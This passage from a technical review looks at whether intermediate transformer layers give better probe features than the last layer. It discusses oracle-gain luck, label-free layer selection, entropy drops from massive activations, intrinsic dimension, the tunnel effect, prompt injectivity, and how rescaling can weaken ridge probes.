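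The second normalisation at 60% depth still beats the last layer on 21 of the 24 tasks. The exceptions are tweet topics, Korean sarcasm and news in Tswana. Clickbait detection improves only from 63.1% to 64.7%, averaged over the nine models.

The split may arise because a text's topic is very useful for predicting its next word, so the last layer retains it. Tone may matter less for any one word. But Sinhala news, a topic task, gains 3.7 points after normalisation, and this set of tasks was not designed to compare tone with topic. Still, a user with a sentiment task has much more reason to try a middle layer than the overall average suggests.

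### The luck in an oracle gain

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose a model has 24 layers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about what a test set of 6,400 texts would produce. The last layer will score 80% on average. The largest of the 24 errors averages 1.95 standard deviations, so the best-scoring layer will score about 81% on average. The oracle gain will be about 1 point, even though no layer is better than any other.

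Real layers have correlated errors. They all face the same test texts, and an unusually hard set lowers every score together. If each pair of layers has errors with correlation ρ, the expected gain from luck is

0.97 × √(1 − ρ)

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this apparent gain is 0.7 points, and at 0.9 it is 0.3. It grows with the number of options. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with eight reading points in each, and the best of these 256 options would look about 1.4 points better than the last layer if all were equally good and their errors were independent. Luck could therefore add more to the gain from choosing the layer and reading point together than to the gain from choosing the layer alone.

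The same reasoning undermines the last column of the table from *Does Representation Matter?* If 24 layers were equally good, a layer other than the last would score best on about 23 of every 24 tasks, or 96%, by chance. That is almost exactly the figure for Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers. The average gains of 2.1 to 4.0 points are better evidence, but Skean and colleagues don't say whether they used the same best layer for all tasks. If they picked a new one for each task, chance inflates the gain on every task, and averaging over more tasks doesn't reduce that inflation.

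A user can avoid the problem by choosing the layer on one set of labelled texts and measuring accuracy on another. In the invented example, the gain would then average zero. Another remedy is to use a fixed rule instead of picking the best layer for each model. Reading the second normalisation at 60% depth in every model recovers 2.4 of the 2.9 points of joint gain, so luck probably accounts for little of the language result. The rule still came from the same models and tasks, so it would be worth testing on new ones.

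A third option is to choose the layer without using labels at all. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, tested this on 25 models with 66 to 581 million weights and on 13 datasets. They compute a score for each layer from the vectors of unlabelled texts. The score is higher if

- the vectors spread over many directions
- the strengths of those directions do not follow a simple power law
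- no direction is vastly weaker than the strongest, and neighbouring texts are spread out locally
- the layer is about 80% of the way up, though this counts for relatively little

Their largest test covers 383 combinations of model, dataset and pooling for models like BERT. The oracle gain is 3.0 points, and the layer with the highest score gains 1.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.54. Since the score uses no test labels, lucky test results can't inflate the 1.2 points the way they can inflate the oracle gain. But the team compared several versions of the formula on these same combinations, so the 1.2 may still be slightly too high. The other 1.8 points of the oracle gain are a mix of luck and real advantages that choosing by score misses.

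The last layer was the best in 23.5% of these combinations. If all layers in a 12-layer model were equally good, each would be best about 8% of the time. So the last layer is best more often than chance would predict, even though some other layer usually beats it.

### Pooling changes the best depth

In the same study, the best layer depended heavily on how the token vectors were pooled. It was in the first third of the model in 61% of runs when Batra and colleagues averaged all the token vectors, but in the last third in 67% of runs when they used BERT's special summary token. The summary token starts with no information about the text and has to gather it from the other tokens through attention, which may explain why it works best in later layers. Their method for choosing a layer without labels gained 2.5 points with averaging and 0.6 with the summary token.

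Odonnat and colleagues used only averaging for their results on Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, so their 60% rule may not suit someone who uses the last token instead.

Batra and colleagues found almost no gain for next-token models, just 0.1 points from the label-free choice and 1.6 from the oracle. These gains may be smaller than in the other studies because of the task rather than next-token training. They tested these models only on multiple-choice questions, such as which of two endings makes sense, and on such questions the label-free choice gained just 0.06 points across all types of model. The four next-token models in the main study were also small, with at most half a billion weights.

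### Evidence of a dip at mid-depth

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the claim that middle layers perform best. It reports MTEB results for every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two text embedders. For classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance rose through the early layers, dipped or stalled at around 40% to 60% of the depth, and recovered near the top. Reranking scores hardly changed with depth, and clustering scores mostly improved. Performance typically peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last one.

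They also tested whether each layer represents meaning or merely wording. The test uses three sentences, as in this invented example:

- A black dog chases a white cat.
- A white cat is running away from a black dog.
- A white dog chases a black cat.

The first two sentences describe the same event, while the third shares nearly all its words with the first. A layer passes if its vectors for the first two sentences are closer to each other than either is to the third. With averaged token vectors, the pass rate often fell in the middle layers, and only the later layers more reliably separated paraphrases from sentences with similar wording but different meanings.

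The disagreement is hard to dismiss because Rizwan and colleagues used the same benchmark as Skean and colleagues and two of the same model families as Odonnat and colleagues. Differences in the exact depth explain some of the disagreement. Odonnat and colleagues read features at 60% depth, the upper edge of the dip, and found the best layers between 50% and 70%. Their Llama 3 1B (part of the Llama 3.2 release) also does worse at 60% of the stream than at the end, as expected if there is a dip.

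Scaling could explain more. If some tokens have very long vectors in the middle of the network, averaging the raw stream would make those layers look poor, whereas normalising each token first would reveal useful features. This would explain why the stream gains so little at 60% depth while the second normalisation gains so much. Rizwan and colleagues rescaled the vectors in their three-sentence test only after averaging, which is too late to stop one token from dominating. Repeating their tests on the second normalisation would show whether this explanation is right.

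The best layer of the residual stream can be anywhere from the middle to just before the end, depending on the model and the task, so for now "the middle layers are best" is too simple a rule.

### Models trained as text embedders

A text embedder is a model trained further to produce good vectors for whole texts. The usual method is contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. This training normally acts on the pooled last layer, so the last layer should be much more likely to be the best one in an embedder than in a model without this training.

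The results partly support this. In the two embedders that Rizwan and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and the 12-billion-weight KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3, scores rose sharply in the upper part of the network. They too usually peaked in the last few layers, but not consistently at the final one. LLM2Vec, whose 8-billion-weight version is Llama 3 after unsupervised contrastive training, still scored 2.1 points higher at its best layer than at its last. The gain for Pythia 410M was larger, at 3.5 points, but the models differ so much in size that the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the training.

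In four smaller embedders, Batra and colleagues found that the best layers were near the end when they read the summary token or the last token, but early when they averaged the token vectors. This is surprising because developers commonly train such models by averaging the last layer's vectors, which should make averaging work best at that layer. Across the group, the layer chosen without labels beat the last layer by 2.3 points. So contrastive training doesn't guarantee that the last layer is best, at least in small models.

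Odonnat and colleagues also compared Gemma 3 with several embedders on their 24 tasks. This comparison bears on whether reading features from a well-chosen layer makes a separate embedder unnecessary.

| Model | Average accuracy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding | 71.6 | 2.1 |
| Multilingual E5 large, instruction-tuned | 66.4 | 4.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 64.4 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, second normalisation at 60% | 64.2 | 5.2 |
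| Gemma 3 4B, second normalisation at 60% | 63.1 | 5.9 |
| GritLM-7B | 63.1 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, last layer | 61.5 | 7.1 |

Changing the reading point brings Gemma 3 12B almost level overall with EmbeddingGemma, which Google built from Gemma 3 by further training. EmbeddingGemma is far smaller, though, which makes the result less impressive. The two models also differ widely on individual tasks. On the tone of financial news, EmbeddingGemma gets 86.5% right and Gemma 3 12B only 64.2%, which is below the score from its own last layer. On news in Siswati, another southern African language, Gemma 3 12B gets 76.4% and EmbeddingGemma 57.0%. A better reading point is an easy improvement for someone who already runs the larger model, but further training can expose some features that no fixed reading point does.

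### Vision models and distance from the pretraining data

The vision experiments help show when intermediate layers are useful, because the datasets differ widely in how closely they resemble the pretraining images. Odonnat and colleagues tested 15 models, from 22 million to 7 billion weights, on 18 datasets. These include ordinary photographs of pets, flowers or food, as well as doodles (Quickdraw), infographics and microscope images of cells (RxRx1).

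In vision, where features are read within a layer matters more than which layer they are read from. The activation inside the feedforward step was the best reading point in 65% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. Reading it at the last layer improved on the residual stream in 64% of them and recovered 42% of the gain from choosing both layer and reading point, while the best layer of the stream recovered 32%. The activation is wider than the stream, but width alone doesn't explain its success, because the equally wide first feedforward stage did worse than the stream. In the smallest of the ViT models, which learned from labelled images, reading the activation at the last layer lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%.

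The oracle gain was larger on harder datasets. Odonnat and colleagues define difficulty as the last layer's average error across all 15 models, and its rank correlation with the joint gain is 0.87. This is partly because a dataset with 1% error can't gain more than one point. Easier datasets can still lose a larger share of their errors. In the DINOv2 model with 307 million weights, the best point adds just 1.0 point on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but removes 38% of the errors. On Quickdraw it adds 8.4 points and removes 21%. Over all 18 datasets, the average share removed is about 17% for the nine easiest and 12% for the nine hardest. High error also doesn't necessarily mean that the images are far from the pretraining data, since telling 100 types of aircraft apart is hard even in ordinary photographs.

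A second experiment gives better evidence about distance. The team trained probes on clean images from CIFAR-10, which has ten everyday categories, and tested them on copies with blur, noise, snow or altered contrast at three levels of severity. As severity increased, the oracle gain rose and the best layer moved earlier. Higher error rates alone could explain the larger gain, but not the move to earlier layers.

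This helps reconcile the results with those in *Layer by Layer*. Skean and colleagues found that accuracy rose all the way to the last layer in four vision models: ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE. Only AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch much as a language model predicts text, did best at an intermediate layer. They concluded that this kind of pretraining, called autoregressive, makes the middle layers better.

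Their test, however, used only ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs. The ViT models in Odonnat and colleagues' study were pretrained on a larger collection that contains it, and on such familiar images, intermediate layers have little advantage. But on Quickdraw they clearly beat the last layer in all four model families in that study, only one of which, AIMv2, is autoregressive. AIMv2 doesn't stand out. Its 307-million-weight model has an average joint gain of 1.8 points, against 1.7 for DINOv3, 2.4 for DINOv2 and 4.4 for ViT. AIMv2 also learns to predict text, so it doesn't test the AIM result cleanly, but the choice of dataset seems to matter at least as much as the pretraining objective.

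Model families with more pretraining had smaller gains. The table gives the approximate number of image tokens each family processed and the share of errors that the best reading point removed.

| Family | Image tokens in pretraining | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.25 trillion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | 1.75 trillion | 12.1% |
| AIMv2 | 3.15 trillion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | 3.90 trillion | 7.6% |

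A model trained on more images is more likely to have been trained on some like those in the new task, which would make its last layer more useful. But the four model families also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality, and Odonnat and colleagues stress that the relationship is not necessarily causal.

Their language model results don't support extending it to text. Qwen3 had the most pretraining, at 36 trillion tokens, and the largest gains. Within the Gemma 3 family, the gain from the second normalisation rises from 2.0 to 2.6 points as pretraining grows from 2 to 12 trillion tokens, though the models also get larger. Qwen3's developers also trained it further as a chat and reasoning model, whereas the Gemma 3 versions in the study had only been pretrained. That extra training may have made Qwen3's last layer more specialised.

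## What the last layers do to a representation

Researchers most often attribute the last layer's weaker scores to specialisation, meaning that the final blocks replace general features with whatever helps predict the next token. Others argue that the middle layers compress the text in a useful way, or that they spread it over more dimensions. Under all of these explanations, some intermediate layer should beat the last, so layer-by-layer scores can't show which is right. Experiments that change the proposed cause are more informative, but few exist.

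### One architecture trained on three objectives

If the pretraining objective shapes the upper layers, the same network trained on another objective should show a different pattern. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested this in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* by training a small six-layer transformer separately on next-token prediction, masked-token prediction and translation, with the same source sentences and starting weights each time. For translation, they examined only the encoder, which reads the source sentence and passes its vectors to a second network that generates the translation. The encoder's top layer therefore doesn't predict tokens directly.

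They estimated how much a token's vector reveals about which token it came from. The measure is mutual information:

I(token; vector) = H(token) − H(token | vector)

The first term is the uncertainty about the token before seeing the vector, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If "is" and "was" are equally common, the mutual information is one bit when the vector always identifies the token, and zero when both words have the same distribution of vectors.

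Computing this directly for vectors of 512 numbers is impractical, so the team collected 5 million vectors per layer for the 1,000 most frequent tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters and used each vector's cluster number in its place.

Information about the current token fell from layer to layer in the next-token model, and fell much less in the translation encoder. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, as attention brought it back from the surrounding tokens. When the masked model received random replacement tokens, information about the replacement fell with depth while information about the correct token rose. So the top layers rebuild the correct token, which is what the model was trained to predict.

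Grammatical information followed a similar pattern. A supertag describes how a word combines with the words on its left and right. In the next-token model, information about the left-hand part of the supertag built up and then faded as information about the right-hand part formed. In the masked model, supertag information declined in the upper layers.

Voita and colleagues doubted their estimate because mutual information is hard to measure from finite samples in many dimensions, so they checked it with nearest neighbours. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of easily confused words and counted how often the closest vectors belonged to the same word. The curves from this check looked very similar to those from the mutual information estimate.

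However, both methods depend on distances between vectors. If a token's identity moved into a few directions that vary little, clusters and neighbours would mostly not reflect it, but a linear probe might still recover it. The results therefore show that identity matters less to the overall arrangement of the vectors, but not that it is gone.

The experimental design is better than the measurement. Models trained on different objectives differed far more than models with different random starting weights, so the objective clearly affects what the layers hold. But the models were small, and the experiment did not include whole-text tasks such as sentiment.

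### What happens when a layer is missing

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in four trained GPT-2 models and four trained Pythia models, then compared the next-token predictions with those of the unmodified models. The altered models typically kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one.

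The first and last layers were more fragile. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions. Swapping the last two layers also ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's mostly unchanged. *SHARP* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B, where replacing a layer's feedforward step with a neighbouring layer's usually did little harm except in the first and last layers.

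Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements to propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenisation (first layers) | Joins pieces of words and names | Damage from deleting the first layer; early attention goes mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering (to about the middle) | Builds features of the text | Little progress towards the final prediction, while other studies find rising probe accuracy |
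| Prediction ensembling (from about the middle) | Turns features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and peak at about 85% of depth |
| Residual sharpening (last few layers) | Removes features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

They measured progress towards the prediction with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix U to an intermediate layer. They classified neurons by their effect on token scores. A neuron in the feedforward step adds a multiple of a fixed vector w to the stream, and Uw gives its effect on the score of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises a few scores, and a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few.

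To test the third stage, they trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would be "ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single neuron, as expected if many neurons each contribute a little to the prediction.

The fourth stage matters most for last-layer adaptation, but it has the weakest evidence. A model can lower the score of "cat" without removing the information that a text is about pets. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons may delete old features, rule out invalid tokens or adjust the model's confidence. In some Pythia models the prediction became less certain in the final layers, which fits confidence adjustment better than sharpening. The deletion experiments measured only next-token predictions, so they don't settle whether suppression removes information either. A direct test would be to switch off the suppression neurons and check whether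 a probe on the last layer improves.

A simpler possibility is that later layers make a feature relatively smaller without removing it. Lad and colleagues found that the feedforward steps add their largest changes shortly before the output. A feature from the middle of the network would then make up a smaller share of the last layer's representation, and a probe that penalizes large weights could miss it for that reason alone.

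### Measuring compression with entropy

The compression account starts from a measurement in *Layer by Layer*. Skean and colleagues put the token vectors of a text into a matrix Z, one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the total squared length of the vectors along one direction. Dividing by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives shares pᵢ, and the matrix-based entropy is

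S = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

They mostly use this version, which belongs to a larger family of entropies. If r directions have equal shares, S = log r, so e^S is roughly the number of directions in use. A low value means a few directions dominate.

Effective rank is a closely related measure that uses the singular values (the square roots of the eigenvalues) in the same formula and then takes the exponential. Squaring the singular values exaggerates their differences, so the effective rank is never smaller than e^S. For example, with singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75 and e^S is 1.38. Skean and colleagues state the reverse inequality, which is wrong for this definition.

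The rows of Z can be the token vectors of one text (prompt entropy) or one averaged vector from each of many texts (dataset entropy). In Pythia, a next-token model, prompt entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and then recovers. It stays high throughout BERT, and it varies less across layers in Mamba than in Pythia. Skean and colleagues suggest that next-token training makes the middle layers filter out detail, leaving a good balance of signal and noise.

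### How one token can cause the drop

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the drop to a single token, the special marker that many language models place at the beginning of every text. In the early layers of most of the models tested, the length of this token's vector grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations.

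Let M be the squared length of the marker's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α be the average squared cosine of the angle between the marker and each other token, weighted by squared length. The team proves that

λ₁ ≥ M + αR

The proof uses the fact that the largest eigenvalue is at least the total squared length along any direction. The marker contributes M along its own direction, and the other tokens contribute αR.

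Take an invented text with a marker and three other tokens, whose vectors have three numbers each:

- marker: (10, 0, 0)
- token A: (1, 2, 0)
- token B: (1, −2, 0)
- token C: (0, 0, 2)

Here M = 100 and R = 5 + 5 + 4 = 14. The squared cosines are 1/5, 1/5 and 0, so αR = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 and the bound is 102. The eigenvalues are 102, 8 and 4, so the bound is exact. One direction holds 102/114, or 89%, of the total.

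The theorem also limits the entropy. With p = (M + αR)/(M + R) and r directions in all,

S ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

In the example this gives at most 0.41, and the true value is 0.40. The next table changes only the length of the marker.

| Marker's length | Largest share | Entropy | Entropy without the marker | Entropy after rescaling every token to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
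| 2 | 44% | 1.06 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.08 |

The entropy collapses even though tokens A, B and C never change. In a next-token model, the marker comes before the text and can't use information from it, so the marker's vector is the same for every text. A drop in entropy caused by the marker is therefore poor evidence that the model has compressed the text's content.

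The last column may also explain why, in *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues found the sharp drop in the residual stream but only mild compression in the normalised inputs and in the outputs of the attention and feedforward steps. Normalisation rescales the marker to a length similar to that of the other tokens.

Odonnat and colleagues left special markers out of their averages, so the marker is unlikely to explain why normalisation helped their probes so much. Massive activations can also occur on delimiters, and these might account for some of the gain.

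### Does the entropy drop improve features?

The evidence that massive activations cause the drop is good. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in the marker's length and in the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. When the team removed only the feedforward output added to the marker in the first block of Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

Attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the marker, also disappeared. The marker adds almost nothing to the other tokens, so these heads leave them nearly unchanged. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude that models mix information between tokens in the first 20% of their depth, compress it until about 85%, and refine individual tokens after that.

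To connect these phases to performance, they compared two ways of answering the same multiple-choice science questions. Linear probes did best on layers 25% to 75% of the way through the model. With the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until about the middle and then rose towards the end. Next-token prediction on Wikipedia text was also best at the last layer. They conclude that embedding tasks benefit from compression, while generation needs the later refinement.

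The generation result is partly built into the test, because training fitted the output matrix only to the last layer. The probing result matches the compression phase only loosely, since that phase covers 65% of the network and a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two times in three. Most importantly, the team did not report probe results after removing the massive activation. Their intervention shows what causes low entropy, but the link from low entropy to better features is only a correlation.

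Other results make that link doubtful:

- Intermediate layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, which lack Pythia's deep drop.
- Skean and colleagues compared Llama 3 with two LLM2Vec embedders built from it. One had higher prompt entropy than Llama 3 and the other had lower.
- Rizwan and colleagues found the same entropy curve, but the mid-depth dip in their results came near its lowest point and just after it.

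Skean and colleagues report a strong association between entropy and task scores across the layers of Pythia 410M. They measured it with distance correlation, which has no sign, so the result doesn't show whether high or low entropy goes with better scores.

A model with narrower middle layers could provide a cleaner test of the compression account. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes one that avoids the collapse seen in its ordinary baseline. If the middle layers of such a model lost their advantage on classification tasks, the compression account would be much more plausible.

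### Counting dimensions from neighbours

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, seem to report the opposite of compression. They studied five next-token prediction models, each with about 7 to 8 billion weights and 32 layers. They took the last token's vector at every layer for tens of thousands of 20-token passages, then estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions needed to describe its vectors locally.

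The estimate relies on how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. In d dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows roughly as r^d. If μ is the distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbour divided by the distance to the k-th, then roughly

d = log 2 / log μ

On a line, you have to go twice as far to find twice as many neighbours. On a flat surface, you have to go only 41% farther, and in 20 dimensions only 3.5% farther. The full method fits the dimension d to the distance ratios for all the points at once.

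In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension peaked between about layer 6 and layer 20, and in the fifth, OPT, between layers 17 and 23. The peak disappeared when the team shuffled the words, and untrained models had none. During the peak, probes became less accurate on surface details such as sentence length, while their accuracy on grammar and meaning was at or near its maximum. Accuracy on film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there.

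Later work finds similar peaks in intrinsic dimension. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) reports a peak in the middle layers of every model it tested and a second peak in later layers of some. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a peak of about 19 to 22 dimensions in six smaller models.

The peak doesn't explain why the last layer would be worse, though. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sentiment and toxicity accuracy stayed high after the peak. The peak therefore suggests where useful features first become available, but not that later layers discard them. Odonnat and colleagues found a clear drop on sentiment, which may be because they averaged over tokens, whereas Cheng and colleagues probed the last token.

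Cheng and colleagues also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better (a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and prediction error). But the 15 data points come from only five models, and they say that establishing cause will require experiments that remove layers or restrict their dimension.

### How entropy can be low while dimension is high

Entropy and intrinsic dimension can give conflicting results and both be correct, because they describe different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text, including the huge marker. Cheng and colleagues measure intrinsic dimension using one token from each of many texts, and that token is never the marker.

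Entropy and intrinsic dimension would sometimes disagree even on the same vectors. Suppose a cloud of points has a variance of 1,000 along one direction and 1 along each of 20 others. The first direction accounts for 98% of the total variance, so e^S is only about 1.2. But a point's close neighbours can differ from it in all 21 directions, so with enough points the intrinsic dimension would be near 21. Conversely, points along a thin wire bent through many directions have an intrinsic dimension of 1 but a high entropy.

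A middle layer can have one dominant direction and still hold many fine distinctions between texts, which is a good reason not to choose a layer by its entropy alone.

*Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (Tai, 2025) took a more cautious approach in studying bacterial DNA with Evo, a 32-layer DNA model that relies mostly on a convolution-like operation instead of attention. The effective rank of Evo's vectors rose to about 1,600 at layers 9 and 10, then fell sharply at layer 11 as the vectors of a few tokens became very large. Tai chose layer 10, just before the drop, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues would expect good features during it.

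Tai chose layer 10 partly for numerical reasons. The model ran in bfloat16, which can represent only multiples of 8 between 1,024 and 2,048, so adding 3 to 1,024 leaves 1,024. Rounding can therefore erase small changes to massive activations. Random and repetitive DNA produced the same jump at layer 11, so the sequences' biological content did not cause it. Tai selected layer 10 from these measurements without comparing how well each layer predicted antibiotic resistance, so the study supports layer 10 as a numerically safe choice but not yet as the best one.

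### The tunnel effect in image classifiers

The clearest case of late layers damaging features comes from image classifiers trained on labelled data. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) found that these networks split into two parts. The early part, the extractor, makes the training categories linearly separable. The rest, the tunnel, adds little accuracy and compresses the features. In a 19-layer network trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, probes reached 95% of the final accuracy by layer 7. In the tunnel, the number of directions with non-negligible variance fell to roughly the number of categories.

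Compression hurt performance on new tasks but not on the original one. Probes trained to recognise ten categories from CIFAR-100, a related dataset, usually worked best on the last layer before the tunnel. Networks trained on fewer categories had longer tunnels and lost accuracy on new images at an earlier layer. This makes sense, since a network can tell ten categories apart without preserving other differences between images.

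Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* that the tunnel effect is far from universal. They trained 64 networks and compared the layer before the output with the best layer on new datasets. On average, the layer before the output kept 64% of the best layer's accuracy when training used only the original images, and 78% when it also used random crops and flips. Training with more categories or at higher resolution also weakened the tunnel. Among widely used networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, they found a tunnel only in ResNet-50.

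These results are weak evidence about language models. The tunnel effect shows that a narrow training task, such as sorting images into ten categories, can make late layers transfer badly. Next-token prediction is much broader, since the model chooses among many thousands of tokens and trains on very diverse text, so the image results would predict a weak tunnel at most. Compression also continues to the output in many of these image classifiers, whereas prompt entropy in next-token models recovers before the end.

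### Which causes researchers have tested

To support one of these explanations, an experiment must change the proposed cause and then measure features that a new task could use, and few of the experiments do both.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they measured afterwards | Features for new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | The objective, with architecture and source text fixed | Token identity, neighbouring words, supertags | Only supertags |
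| Removal of features by late layers | Deleted or swapped layers | Next-token predictions | No |
| Compression by massive activations | One feedforward output for the marker | Entropy, attention sinks, vector lengths | No |
| High intrinsic dimension | Word order in the input | Intrinsic dimension | No |
| Tunnel effect | Categories, image resolution, crops and flips | Probe accuracy on new images | Yes, but only in image classifiers |

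For language models, the pretraining objective is the best-supported explanation, because Voita and colleagues changed the objective and found that the layers changed too. The compression account would be easy to test by removing the massive activation from Llama 3 8B and repeating the sentiment and clickbait probes at every layer. If the middle layers still beat the last one, low entropy is not what makes them useful. If their advantage disappeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because removing the massive activation also removes the attention sinks and might damage the model in other ways.

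## Whether the information is gone or only harder to read

A lower probe score at the last layer doesn't by itself show that the later blocks destroyed a feature. We can answer part of the question with information theory alone.

### What depth can and cannot add

Let Y be a text's label and H(l) the vectors of all its tokens after l blocks. The data-processing inequality then reads

I(Y; H(0)) ≥ I(Y; H(1)) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; H(L))

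where I(Y; H) is the mutual information between the label and the vectors.

This rule applies only to whole layers, so a single vector can still gain information from the surrounding tokens. That is how single vectors in Voita and colleagues' masked language model could regain a token's identity.

An average over tokens can gain information too. Suppose a text has two tokens, each holding +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the first token's number. Half the time the numbers differ and their average is 0, which gives no information about the label, so the average holds half a bit about the label. If the next block overwrites the second number with a copy of the first, the average equals the label and holds the full bit, although the layer as a whole has lost the second number. A probe on averaged vectors can therefore improve with depth without breaking the rule.

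In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) assume that BERT never gives two tokens in different contexts exactly the same vector. If so, one could recover the sentence from BERT's output, which means the output holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They argue that asking whether BERT adds information therefore makes no sense, and that researchers should instead study how easy the information is to extract.

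Their measurements also show that a low probe score can be misleading. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. Under their assumption, BERT's vector identifies the word, so it can't hold less information than fastText's. Yet in six of eleven languages, the probes extracted less information about parts of speech from BERT, by up to 0.13 bits per word (in Turkish). This happened even though they trained 50 neural networks for each estimate and kept the best. If their assumption holds, the shortfall must come from the probes and their limited training data.

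### Can two texts share a vector?

For next-token models, the assumption that different texts get different vectors now has a proof. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, show that the last token's vector almost surely identifies the entire prompt. The argument has four steps:

1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights.
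2. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
3. It is not zero everywhere, because one can choose weights that separate the prompts, for example by making an attention head copy the first token that differs.
4. Random starting weights therefore avoid a collision with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into one.

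Someone could still construct a collision deliberately by giving two vocabulary entries the same embedding.

The team also looked for collisions in trained models and found none among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two last-token vectors was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. Vectors can also grow with depth, so the increase doesn't show that later layers separate texts better.

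Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered prompts from the vectors with an algorithm that works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. However, it needs the vectors of all the tokens at one layer. They leave efficient recovery from the last token's vector alone to future work.

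Real models also round their numbers, which the proof doesn't account for. According to *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025), rounding can't make two vectors in a finite set identical if it moves each vector by less than half the smallest distance between any two of them. But a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds only 65,536 bits, and identifying one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes up to 17 bits, so some prompts of more than about 3,900 tokens must produce the same vector.

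A headline is far shorter than that, so the claim that the last layer lacks the information, taken literally, is almost certainly false for headlines, at least if the head's input is the last token's vector. The theorem doesn't cover averaged vectors, though a similar proof might.

But this result shows little about usefulness, because it also holds for a network with random weights. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. If each sentence had a unique whole number, that number would contain as much information about the sentence's grammar or tone as BERT's vectors do, but no practical classifier could use it.

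### How rescaling alone can ruin a probe

A block can make a feature nearly useless to a probe just by rescaling it. Suppose a middle layer outputs h = (a, b), where b is +1 for clickbait and −1 for ordinary news, and a is an unrelated number that varies about as much. The last layer outputs (100a, 0.01b). Dividing the first entry by 100 and multiplying the second by 100 restores h, so no information is lost.

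Now fit a ridge regression, which chooses the weights w to minimise

Σ (y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

where λ is the penalty on large weights. If a feature has typical size s and no correlation with the others, n examples give it this share of the weight it would have without the penalty:

n s² / (n s² + λ)

With 100 examples and λ = 1, the share for b is 100/101, or 99%, at the middle layer. At the last layer, it is 0.01/1.01, or 1%.

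A small weight on b would do no harm if the probe put no weight on a. In a sample of 100, however, a and b will typically have a chance correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, and the penalty barely limits the weight on 100a. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and a bell-shaped distribution for a.

| | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.001a + 0.99b | 0.099a + 0.0098b |
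| Accuracy on new texts | 100% | 54% |

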